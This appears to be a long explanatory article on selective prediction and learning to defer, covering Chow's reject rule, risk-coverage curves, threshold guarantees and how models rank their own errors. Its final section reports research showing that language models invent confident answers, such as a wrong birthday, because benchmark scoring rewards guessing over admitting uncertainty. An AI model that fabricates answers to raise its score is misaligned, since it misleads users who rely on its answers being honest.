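# Learning to Defer and Selective Prediction: How a Machine Decides Which Cases to Leave to a Human

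## What does it mean for a machine to decide who decides?

Selective prediction and learning to defer are two machine learning methods for dividing cases between a model and people. Under selective prediction, the model gives no answer on cases where it would probably be wrong. Under learning to defer, it passes a case to a particular person or group when they are more likely than the model to be right. Both methods address a defect of ordinary classifiers, which sort each case into one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier returns a category for every input, even a blurred image or one unlike anything in its training data, and its guesses look the same as its reliable answers. Engineers were already working on this problem in the 1950s, with machines that read printed numerals. Later writers have considered medicine, credit, hiring and the courts, where a wrong answer can do serious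 harm and a human expert is often available.

The machine "decides who decides" in the limited sense that it applies a rule to each new case. People either write the rule beforehand or set the procedure by which a computer learns it from past cases. The rule may depend only on how reliable the model is, or also on how reliable the person is. The program may apply it before the person has looked at the case, or the person may instead apply it after seeing the machine's answer.

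Suppose a hospital has a classifier that gives each chest X-ray one of five labels: normal, pneumonia, fluid around the lung, collapsed lung or suspicious mass. A radiologist at the hospital can read the same X-rays. For each X-ray, one label has to go into the patient's record.

### Confidence, accuracy and side information

The data the classifier receives about a case, here the pixels of the film, are the case's features, written x. From x the classifier computes a class probability for each label. For one film it might give 62% for pneumonia, 25% for fluid, 8% for a mass, 3% for a collapsed lung and 2% for normal. It answers with the most probable label, pneumonia, and the usual measure of its confidence is that label's probability, 62%.

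Let m(x) be the actual chance that the model's label is right on a film with features x. The model's confidence is an estimate of m(x) and can be a bad one. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right on 80% of the films it labels with 80% confidence. Calibration only has to hold on average over all the films that share a confidence level. Suppose two-thirds of the 80% films come from adults, for whom m(x) is 95%, and one-third come from children, for whom m(x) is 50%. The average is 80%, so the model is calibrated on these films, but a rule that treats confidence as m(x) will rely on the model too much for children and too little for adults.

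The matching quantity for the radiologist is human accuracy, h(x), the probability that the radiologist is right on a film with features x. The hospital has to estimate h(x) from old films that the radiologist labelled and whose true diagnosis later became known.

Radiologists also have side information, which is anything they know about a case that the model does not receive, such as the patient's fever, an earlier scan, or a conversation with the ward. Side information raises h(x) if the radiologist uses it well, but a rule based on the film alone can account only for its average effect. Two patients may have nearly identical films, while the radiologist knows that one has had lung cancer and knows nothing about the other. The radiologist's chances of a correct reading then differ between the two patients, but the rule must treat them alike.

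A rejector is the function that determines, from a case's features, whether the model answers or withholds. The simplest rejector compares the model's confidence with a threshold, such as 90%. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey of the field, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) distinguish two reasons for withholding. One is ambiguity, as when a chest X-ray lies near the border between pneumonia and fluid. The other is novelty, as when a model trained on adults receives a child's X-ray. A confidence threshold suits ambiguity but is less useful for novelty, because a classifier may be highly confident about a kind of image that was absent from its training data. Many rejectors for novelty therefore ignore the classifier's output and test only how far the X-ray is from those in the training data.

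Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If the model answers 800 films out of 1,000 and mislabels 16 of them, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. Either figure is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse. A hospital that wants very few errors can let the model answer only the easiest films, and one that wants full coverage can turn off the rejector and accept all of the model's errors. Neither figure measures how well the patients in the other 200 films are cared for, so that care could be excellent or very poor.

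### Four arrangements

The hospital can combine the classifier and the radiologist in four ways. The classifier runs first in all of them. They differ in what it passes to the radiologist and in who makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | First move, and what it rests on | Second move, and what it rests on | Whose answer stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The model answers or withholds, from the film alone | None | The model's, or nobody's |
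| Deferral | The model answers or passes the film on, from the film and an estimate of the radiologist's accuracy on such films | The radiologist labels the films passed on, from the film and side information | The model's on the films it keeps, the radiologist's on the rest |
| Shortlist | The model lists the plausible labels, from the film alone | The radiologist picks a label, from the film, side information and the list | The radiologist's |
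| Override | The model labels every film, from the film alone | The radiologist accepts or replaces the label, from the film, side information and the model's answer | The model's if the radiologist accepts it, otherwise the radiologist's |

For the film with 62% for pneumonia, m(x) = 0.62 if that figure is accurate. The hospital has set the threshold for unaided answers at 90%.

With abstention, the model withholds its label but doesn't determine what happens next. The film may go to the radiologist or sit in a queue, or a technician may take a better one. The rejector is the same whichever happens. In another survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026) point out as a weakness that the withheld cases may be hard for the expert who receives them for the same reasons they were hard for the model.

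With deferral, the radiologist's accuracy matters as well. If the radiologist is right on only 55% of films of this sort, the model should label the film itself despite its low confidence, because passing it on would make a wrong label more likely. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which proposed learning to defer, describes a hypothetical skin cancer model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. An ordinary rejector would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer. Conversely, a film on which the model is 95% reliable may belong with a radiologist who is right 99% of the time, provided the radiologist has time for it. In the paper's scheme, whichever of the two is given the case makes the final decision, so when the model answers, its answer is the system's output and the human makes no separate decision.

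A shortlist for the same film might contain pneumonia and fluid, which together have a probability of 87%, or those two and a mass, which brings the total to 95%. The radiologist then chooses the diagnosis. Ha (1997) described an early version of this idea, "class-selective" rejection, for machines that read documents. The machine rules out only the unlikely characters. Its answer counts as correct if the true character is among those left, so the designer can reduce errors by accepting longer lists on average. The current form is the prediction set, a list built to contain the true label with a probability that the designer chooses. The hospital would also have to decide whether the radiologist may pick a label that is not on the list.

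In the override arrangement, the program displays "pneumonia", perhaps with the 62% beside it, and the radiologist accepts or replaces the label. Punzi and colleagues call this human oversight and consider it the simplest and most widely used arrangement. The radiologist decides who decides, using an override rule that may be explicit ("replace the label whenever the patient has no fever") or little more than a hunch.

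That rule uses more information than a rejector does. In Punzi and colleagues' formal definition, the overseer's choice depends on the film, the model's prediction and the expert's own additional knowledge, whereas the rejector in a deferral system works from the film. A radiologist who has heard about the fever can use it in judging whether to trust the machine on this patient. But the radiologist has to look at every film, so the hospital saves less labour, and the outcome depends on how well a person can tell when the machine is wrong. Punzi and colleagues cite evidence that people err in both directions: some distrust a program too much after seeing it fail, and others accept its answers too readily. They treat these failings as one reason to have the machine defer instead, since people then spend their attention on the cases where it adds most, though this works only if the rejector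 can find those cases.

### Where the names come from

The oldest of the four is abstention. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A reading head turned each character into an electrical signal, which could be distorted by worn printing and noise in the equipment, and the machine had to identify the character from that signal. Chow let the machine either choose a character or reject the signal, and assigned a penalty to each outcome. Rejecting a character carried a higher penalty than reading it correctly, and misreading it usually carried a far higher penalty than rejecting it, because undetected errors were the most serious worry in designing such a machine.

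Chow returned to the subject in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), with a general account of how errors and rejections trade off under the best possible rule. That rule withholds a decision when the chance of error exceeds a fixed threshold. Writers on pattern recognition came to call this ability to withhold a reject option.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) chose the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. Chow had assumed that the designer knows the probabilities of the characters and of the distortions, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what a program can achieve when it has only a finite sample of labelled examples to learn from. They complained that most work since Chow's had added a reject mechanism to a particular learning method on the principle "when in doubt, refuse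 to classify", without establishing how good such a mechanism could be. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that labels and one that selects, and judge the pair by its coverage and its risk on the cases it accepts. "Selective prediction" extends the name to models that output something other than a category, such as a number.

None of this work modeled the person who might take over the rejected case. Madras and colleagues included that person in the model's training. Their opening example is a judge who receives a computed risk score in a bail hearing. If the model is unsure about some group of defendants, a standard rejector leaves those cases to the judge, even when the judge is very inaccurate about that group or biased against it. The older method trains the model with a fixed penalty for each case it withholds. In learning to defer, the penalty depends on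 how wrong the human is on that case, so the model is penalized for passing a medical image to a radiologist who will misread it. When the human's loss is the same on every case, the two methods are equivalent, so Madras and colleagues describe rejection as a special case of deferral.

Recent surveys divide the field in different ways. Ruggieri and Pugnana sort methods by what happens once a model's uncertainty is detected: the model abstains, another model takes the case, a human takes it, or the user receives a measure of the uncertainty. Prediction sets belong to the last category. Overriding has no category of its own because all four are actions the program takes. Within abstention, Ruggieri and Pugnana also distinguish "selective prediction", where the designer sets a target for coverage or error, from "learning to reject", where the designer sets a penalty for each withheld answer.

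Punzi and colleagues sort systems by how closely the person and the machine work together. The loosest arrangement is human oversight. Next is "learning to abstain", which includes both rejection and deferral. The closest is "learning together", in which the person and the machine exchange explanations and corrections over many rounds. For the middle group, they gathered 150 papers and selected 100, with 37 on rejection and 63 on deferral, even though research on rejection began about sixty years earlier.

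The vocabulary has not settled. Punzi and colleagues use "abstention" to include handing the case to a named expert. In the narrower sense, it means only that the model gives no answer, whatever happens to the case afterwards, and "deferral" means passing the case to a particular human whose answer becomes the system's. Some authors call deferral "learning under triage". "Coverage" also has two meanings. El-Yaniv and Wiener use it for the cases that the model answers, as does the survey by Punzi and colleagues when it discusses rejection, but the survey's pages on deferral use it for the number of cases that the model may pass on. A coverage of 20% could thus describe a model that labels a fifth of the hospital's films or one that labels four-fifths of them. The older sense, the share that the model answers itself, is standard in work on selective prediction.

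## When should a classifier decline to answer?

The hospital in the example can calculate its 90% threshold, rather than guess it, with the rule that Chow published in 1970. The rule uses two numbers, the penalty for a wrong label and the penalty for an unanswered film.

### Chow's rule

Let a correct label cost nothing, a wrong label cost 1 and a withheld label cost d. The figure d stands for whatever abstaining entails, such as a delay, a second film or a specialist's time, as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the model gives a label that has probability p, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is

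p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p.

The most probable label makes this cost smallest, so the model should give that label if it answers at all. Abstaining costs d whatever the film. The model should therefore answer when 1 − p is no more than d, which is the same as saying that the top probability must be at least 1 − d. (At exactly 1 − d the two choices cost the same.)

If the hospital would accept ten withheld films to avoid one wrong label, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 90%. The classifier would then handle four films as follows.

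| Top probability | Expected cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | Answer |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Answer |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Abstain |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Abstain |

The rule's expected cost on these four films is 0.26. Answering all of them would cost 0.61, and withholding all of them 0.40.

The penalty for abstaining, d, can also be so high that the model should never abstain. With K labels, the top probability is at least 1/K, so the expected loss from answering is at most (K − 1)/K. For the hospital's five labels, that limit is 0.8. If d is above 0.8, the model should label every film, even those it has no information about. With two labels, the limit is 0.5.

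So far every error has counted equally, but missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule for any set of losses, the numbers that measure how bad each mistake is, in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. For each label it could give, the classifier multiplies the loss from each possible mistake by its probability and adds up the results. It chooses the label with the smallest total, and abstains if that total is above d.

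Suppose there are only two labels, "mass" and "clear", and that the loss is 10 for missing a mass, 1 for a false alarm and d = 0.5 for abstaining. If the probability of a mass is q, the expected loss is 10q for the label "clear" and 1 − q for the label "mass". The model should then answer "clear" when q is below 5%, answer "mass" when q is above 50%, and abstain in between. It abstains on a film that is 92% likely to be clear, because either label would have an expected loss of at least 0.8, but it labels a film that is only 60% likely to show a mass. No single threshold on the top probability gives both results. The upper limit on d also changes. Abstaining can now be worthwhile for any d up to about 0.91, which is the expected loss of either label at q = 1/11.

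In practice the designer has only a model's estimates of these probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For two-label problems, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another remedy, choosing the two thresholds directly by minimising total cost on labelled examples.

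However, the rule does not need exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if d is 0.2 in a two-label problem, it is enough to know that a label's probability is above 80%, and the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. An inaccurate estimate leads to the wrong decision only when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. This can happen even with a calibrated model. At d = 0.1, the model that gave 80% confidence to both adults' and children's films would decline to answer on the adults' films, even though it is right on 95% of them.

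### The risk-coverage curve

Often nobody can put a number on d, the penalty for declining to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot, where one would have to quantify the harm of disengaging. The alternative is to look at coverage and selective risk directly.

We can sort ten films with known diagnoses by the model's confidence, then move the threshold down the list one film at a time and calculate both quantities at each step.

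| Film | Confidence | Model's label | Coverage if the threshold is here | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.94 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
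| 9 | 0.62 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.48 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If the model answered films in order of their true risk, lowest first, the curve would never fall as coverage grew. On a real sample it zigzags, because one confident error raises the selective risk sharply when the model has answered only a few films.

The hospital can pick its point on the curve in three ways. It can set a penalty for declining, say d = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.80. It can seek the greatest coverage with a selective risk of at most 15%, or the lowest risk with a coverage of at least 70%. On these ten films, all three give a threshold of 0.80.

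Franc and colleagues prove that the three problems always have solutions of the same form: the optimal rule answers every film below some level of risk and none above it. Suppose a rule instead answered a film with a 30% chance of error and withheld one with a 10% chance. Swapping them would lower the risk without changing coverage, so the rule could not be optimal. If many films sit exactly at the cutoff, the rule may have to answer a random fraction of them to hit its target.

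The level depends on which quantity the hospital fixed. If it fixed a cost, the level is d. If it capped selective risk at 5%, the level is usually well above 5%, because the cap applies to an average. A model that answers 800 films with a 2% chance of error each can add another 100 with a 29% chance each and still average 5%. A hospital that sets only the average may therefore issue labels that it would have refused if it had judged them individually.

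To meet a coverage or risk target, the model's confidence only has to put the films in the right order, and need not be a true probability. Some popular measures of uncertainty get the order wrong. Suppose one film's probability is split 50–50 between two labels, while another has 60% on one label and 10% on each of four others. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, ranks the second film as more uncertain (1.23 against 0.69). But the best label is wrong 50% of the time for the first film and only 40% for the second. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, found this kind of mismatch on questions from Yahoo Answers, where a related score misordered 81% of the pairs made up of one right and one wrong decision. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that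 calibration alone does not repair a bad order. How well current models rank their own errors has to be tested.

### What the area under the curve measures

Researchers usually compare methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve. For the ten films, it is the average of the last column, about 15%, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of the selective risk of a system whose owner picks the coverage at random, with every value equally likely. Hospitals don't choose coverage this way. A hospital that plans to run at 70% coverage should look at the risk there, since two models with equal areas can differ greatly at that point. The area also combines the model's overall accuracy with the quality of its ranking.

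In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to how much weight the area under the risk-coverage curve gives to a few confident errors. If ten films are ranked by confidence, an error on the first counts in the average error at all ten coverage levels and adds 0.29 to the area, while an error on the last counts in only one and adds 0.01.

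This can rank the worse system first. Suppose model A is wrong on the films it ranks 1st, 9th and 10th, and model B is wrong on the films it ranks 4th, 5th, 6th and 10th. A makes fewer errors and also orders its films better, placing a right answer above a wrong one in 67% of possible pairs, against 62.5% for B. Yet B appears to be the better system because its area is smaller, at 0.27 against 0.32 for A.

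Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers at each threshold by the total number of films, including those withheld, before averaging. Each error then counts in proportion to its place in the confidence ranking. The new measure gives A 0.13 and B 0.19, correctly ranking A as better. On large samples it equals half the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence, switching to this measure changed the top three on five of six datasets. In one comparison, on small photographs in ten categories, the old area gave a better score to the system with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. A handful of the better system's 446 errors decided the result, all made with very high confidence on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

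The old area penalises confident errors heavily because it divides by the number of films answered. A hospital might well want a heavy penalty, but these weights don't reflect anyone's estimate of the harm such errors do. Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk for a system already running at a known threshold.

### Can a classifier avoid errors altogether?

A classifier that follows Chow's rule still makes some errors on the cases it answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a classifier that may abstain could be guaranteed to make none after training on a finite number of examples. A classifier that always abstains makes no errors, so the guarantee is useful only if it also ensures some coverage, meaning that the classifier answers some share of cases.

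A classifier can guarantee that every answer it gives is correct if the labels contain no noise and one of the learner's candidate rules labels every case correctly. The learner discards each rule that mislabels a training example. The correct rule is never discarded, so wherever all the remaining rules agree, their answer is right. The classifier answers those cases and abstains on the rest. No other strategy that is certain to avoid errors can answer more cases, because wherever two remaining rules disagree, either one might be the correct rule.

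If the number of candidates is finite, this strategy has guaranteed coverage. With N candidates and m training examples, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is 92.8%. With 10,000 examples it is 99.3%.

The guarantee no longer holds for many infinite families of classifiers, including those that separate two classes with a straight line. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct an example in which the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many examples the learner has, some surviving line separates the stretch of arc between any two neighbouring examples from the rest. The surviving lines therefore agree on almost no cases, and coverage is zero in this worst case. They recover useful coverage when the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

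The noise-free assumption fails in most of medicine, where two patients with identical X-rays can have different diseases. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore ask only that the classifier do as well on the cases it answers as the best rule in the family would do on those same cases. To judge a new case, they retrain the model while forcing it to give that case the opposite label. If the error on the training data barely rises, the data do not settle the case and the model should abstain. This method requires a great deal of retraining. With a linear classifier on six medical datasets, ranking cases this way beat the usual ranking by distance from the decision boundary on five and was indistinguishable from it on the sixth. On one of the five, the usual method's error never fell below 8%, however many cases it withheld, while the new method's error fell steadily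 to zero.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv took a more practical approach. They start with an already trained classifier and look for a threshold that keeps its selective risk below a target. The risk measured on a sample can be lower than the true risk by chance, so their procedure adds a margin to allow for this instead of reading the threshold directly off the risk-coverage curve. It needs m labelled films not used in training, a target risk, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

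1. Sort the films by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the films at or above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Find the error rate b at which a model would make e or fewer errors on n films with probability only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. This b is the upper bound on the true risk.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to take in half of the remaining films. Otherwise raise it by the same method.
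5. Repeat until there have been k rounds, then report the last threshold and its bound.

The equation in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution:

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 films, a target of 2% and δ = 5%. Then k is 10, and each bound may fail with probability 0.5%. The first threshold accepts 500 films. If the model got two of them wrong, its observed error is 0.4% but the bound is 1.84%. That is under 2%, so the search lowers the threshold to accept 750 films. If nine of those are wrong, the observed error is 1.2% but the bound is about 2.6%, so the search raises the threshold to accept 625. The margin between the observed error and the bound is wide when the sample is small. Even with no errors, 500 films would give a bound of 1.05%.

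Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on the same ten-category photographs, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 images to choose each threshold and 5,000 others to check it, with δ set to 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

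The guarantee holds only if the labelled films and the future ones are independent draws from the same population, so a threshold set on adults' films carries no guarantee for children's. It covers the average error rate over all the films answered, and the rate for one group of patients can be far higher. The guarantee applies to the reported bound, which may exceed the target error rate if the confidence scores are poor, so the hospital has to check it. Because the errors already counted determine which threshold the search tries next, a stricter user would fix a list of thresholds beforehand and divide δ by the length of the list.

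The procedure also doesn't guarantee any particular coverage. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, fix a grid of candidate thresholds in advance and compute three bounds that hold together across the whole grid: an upper bound on selective risk, a lower bound on coverage, and a lower bound on the system's value when each abstention carries a penalty. If no threshold satisfies the requirements, the program reports that instead of returning one. On one image dataset, their method could certify coverage 22 percentage points higher than a standard alternative, but on another the alternative did better. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also uses a conformal method, but derives its bound from the stability of the chosen threshold.

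### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Everything so far concerns cases that resemble the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces ambiguity to two causes that more data of the same kind will not fix. Either the features do not determine the label, or the model is too simple for the pattern, as when it uses a straight line to separate classes whose true boundary is curved. Novelty can come from a new kind of patient, a broken sensor, a population that has changed, or an input that somebody designed to fool the model.

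Chow's rule handles overlap between labels exactly, because the probabilities reflect that overlap. Novelty is a gap in the designer's knowledge, and Chow derived the rule by assuming that the designer knows the true probabilities. When estimates replace them, that assumption fails worst on unfamiliar films, for two reasons.

A classifier can be overconfident when it extrapolates beyond its training data. In a simple two-label model, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s grows with distance from the boundary between the labels. A typical film with a score of 2 gets a probability of 88%. A badly overexposed film five times as far from the boundary gets a score of 10 and a probability of 99.995%. The overexposed film passes any threshold the hospital is likely to set, even though no training film was close to it.

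The true answer may also be missing from the list of labels. The classifier's five probabilities must sum to 1, so when an X-ray shows a swallowed coin, the classifier still has to divide 100% among normal, pneumonia, fluid, collapsed lung and mass.

Erlygin and colleagues extend the rule by giving "none of these" its own probability in systems such as face recognition, where a photograph may show someone who is not in the gallery. If the model puts 60% on one known person, 10% on other known people and 30% on a stranger, accepting the match carries a 40% risk of error, and the threshold works as before. But the designer now has to assume how common strangers are and what they look like. The extended rule can also fail when a blurred photograph of a known person looks so unlike the gallery that the model is almost certain it shows a stranger. Erlygin and colleagues add a separate penalty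 for rejections of that kind.

The more common solution is to put a separate, distance-based rejector in front of the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this rejector works with any classifier, and that the classifier doesn't have to run on the films it rejects. But because the rejector ignores the classifier's output, it cannot detect ambiguity, and it may reject unusual films that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Its threshold also does not follow from d, because distance from the training data is not a probability of error.

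## How well do current models know which answers to withhold?

Chow's rule and the threshold methods built on it need a score that ranks the model's answers from most to least reliable. A neural network already produces one, the probability it assigns to its top label. Since 2019 researchers have tried to improve on that score, first by training networks to abstain and later by combining several models. Language models, which write out their answers instead of choosing from a list, have the further problem that most tests do not reward declining to answer.

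### Networks trained to abstain

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) argues that a network should learn which answers to withhold while it learns to classify. It compares this to an exam on ten topics in which students may pick any five questions. A student who studied only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who had to study all ten. Likewise, a network that has to answer only 80% of cases can concentrate on those.

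SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs. The first gives the label. The second gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if that number is above 0.5. The third also predicts a label, but for every training case, and plays no part after training. For a target coverage c, training minimises

½ × [loss on the accepted cases + 32 × max(0, c − coverage)²] + ½ × [loss on all cases],

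where "loss" is a smooth measure of error that a computer can reduce step by step. The squared term penalises the network for answering too few cases. If the target is 80% and the network answers only 70%, it adds 32 × 0.01 = 0.32. The third output is there because the network would otherwise settle too early on which training images to answer, before it had learned any useful features, and would neglect the rest.

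Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. At 80% coverage, it got 0.86% of its answers wrong, against 1.05% for an ordinary network whose answers were ranked by top probability. SelectiveNet has to be trained separately for each coverage target. It also missed its targets on new images, answering 80% of them when the target was 75%, so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold on a separate set of images, which don't need labels. With 5,000 of these images, coverage will be within two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

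Two later methods did better on the same photographs. Deep Gamblers adds "abstain" to the list of labels. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds that label, and uses the network's own predictions to correct its training labels. The paper sets its error rates beside those that the earlier papers reported:

| Method | 100% coverage | 95% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, ordinary network | 6.79% | 4.55% | 2.89% |
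| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 4.16% | 2.43% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 3.49% | 2.19% |
| Self-adaptive training | 6.05% | 3.37% | 1.93% |

At full coverage the network withholds no answers, so its skill at abstaining cannot affect the result. The last two methods also lead in the full-coverage column, so at least some of their advantage at 90% coverage must come from better classification.

Feng and colleagues (2023) ignored the learned selectors and ranked answers by the classifier's own scores, which gave better results at every coverage level on every dataset they tried. They concluded that SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers owe their gains mainly to a better-trained classifier, so training these networks to abstain helped mostly by improving their labels. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) accept Feng's conclusion in *COVER*.

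A learned score can still beat plain confidence if it uses more information. Song and colleagues studied sleep staging, where a program assigns each 30-second stretch of a brain recording to one of five stages. They kept the main classifier's labels and trained a simple formula to predict which were wrong. The formula uses the main classifier's probabilities, those of a second classifier based on hand-designed features, and measures of how far the two disagree. On recordings from 20 people, with a target of 5% errors, the classifier could answer 31.5% of the stretches using plain confidence and 48.8% using the learned score.

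They also made both methods accept the same number of stretches from each person, 20,639 in all. Plain confidence let through 1,467 errors, and the learned score let through 867. A learned score without the second classifier let through 1,198, so a little under half of the improvement came from using more of the main classifier's output. That share is probably an overestimate, because 1,198 is the best result from eight candidate scores.

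Selective risk can also fail to reflect an improvement. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of tiny lipid sacs that are either separate or joined by a thin neck. In some sequences, the evidence could not settle which. Their score compares how well each explanation predicts the next frame. At 80% coverage, it had almost the same error rate as an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged (3.80% against 3.82%). But undecidable cases made up a share of its withheld cases that was four percentage points higher than the ensemble's. The error rate doesn't show this difference because a lucky guess on an undecidable case counts as correct.

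### Why calibration does not guarantee a good ranking

Suppose a model labels 1,000 films, each with 80% confidence, and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain, because any threshold accepts either all the labels or none. A second model gives 99% confidence to its 800 correct labels and 95% to its 200 wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, because every label it gives with 95% confidence is wrong, but a threshold of 97% withholds all the wrong labels and keeps all the correct ones.

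*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a model's ranking falls short of a perfect one. A model with accuracy a and a perfect ranking could answer a share a of the cases without error. At any higher coverage c, its accuracy would be a/c. The model in the ten-film example labelled seven films correctly, so a perfect ranking would have given no errors at 70% coverage, but its actual selective risk there was 14%.

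Some of this gap can't be closed, because patients with identical films can have different diseases. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest to models that are too simple, poor ranking, small samples, imperfect training, and differences between training and test cases.

Recalibration does little to improve how a model ranks films by confidence. If a correction raises or lowers confidence without changing the order, the model accepts the same films at any given coverage. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This can change the order only when there are more than two labels. For example, if one film is split 60–40 between two labels and another has 62% on one label and 9.5% on each of four others, dividing the raw scores by 2 changes their top probabilities to 55% and 39%, which reverses their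 order.

In practice such reversals help only slightly. Rabanser and Papernot compared methods on photographs in 100 categories, using networks of three sizes. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap to a perfect ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found that calibration and ranking moved in opposite directions. They trained two small networks to classify 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, then compared the better network with the average of both. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

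| | Better single network | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Highest coverage with no errors | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal | 10 | 14 |

Averaging pulls probabilities toward the middle, which can worsen calibration. It also lowers the confidence of errors that only one network makes confidently, which damage a ranking most. The figure that rose from 18.3% to 72.8% depends entirely on where the single most confident error falls. The smaller area is better evidence because it appeared in all five test splits. For a screening clinic, the four extra missed abnormalities might matter more than either measure.

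### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", by pointing out that a question is based on a mistake, or by asking for a missing detail. Often it invents an answer instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the company's research, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers.

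*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while declining scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score even when a model picks someone's birthday at random, where p is 1/365. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth gave partial credit, though its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

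Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions without guessing. On the other 40, one model guesses and gets ten right, while the other declines to answer. The model that guesses scores higher, 70 to 60, despite giving 30 wrong answers when the other gives none.

Kalai and colleagues would subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Let the penalty be k. The expected score of an answer is then

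p × 1 − (1 − p) × k,

which is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) = t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t).

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Subtracting each score from 1 and dividing by 1 + k gives a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and 1/(1 + k), which equals 1 − t, for abstaining. The loss for abstaining is Chow's d, so Chow's threshold of 1 − d equals t.

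| Threshold t | Penalty k | Equivalent cost of abstaining, d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 |

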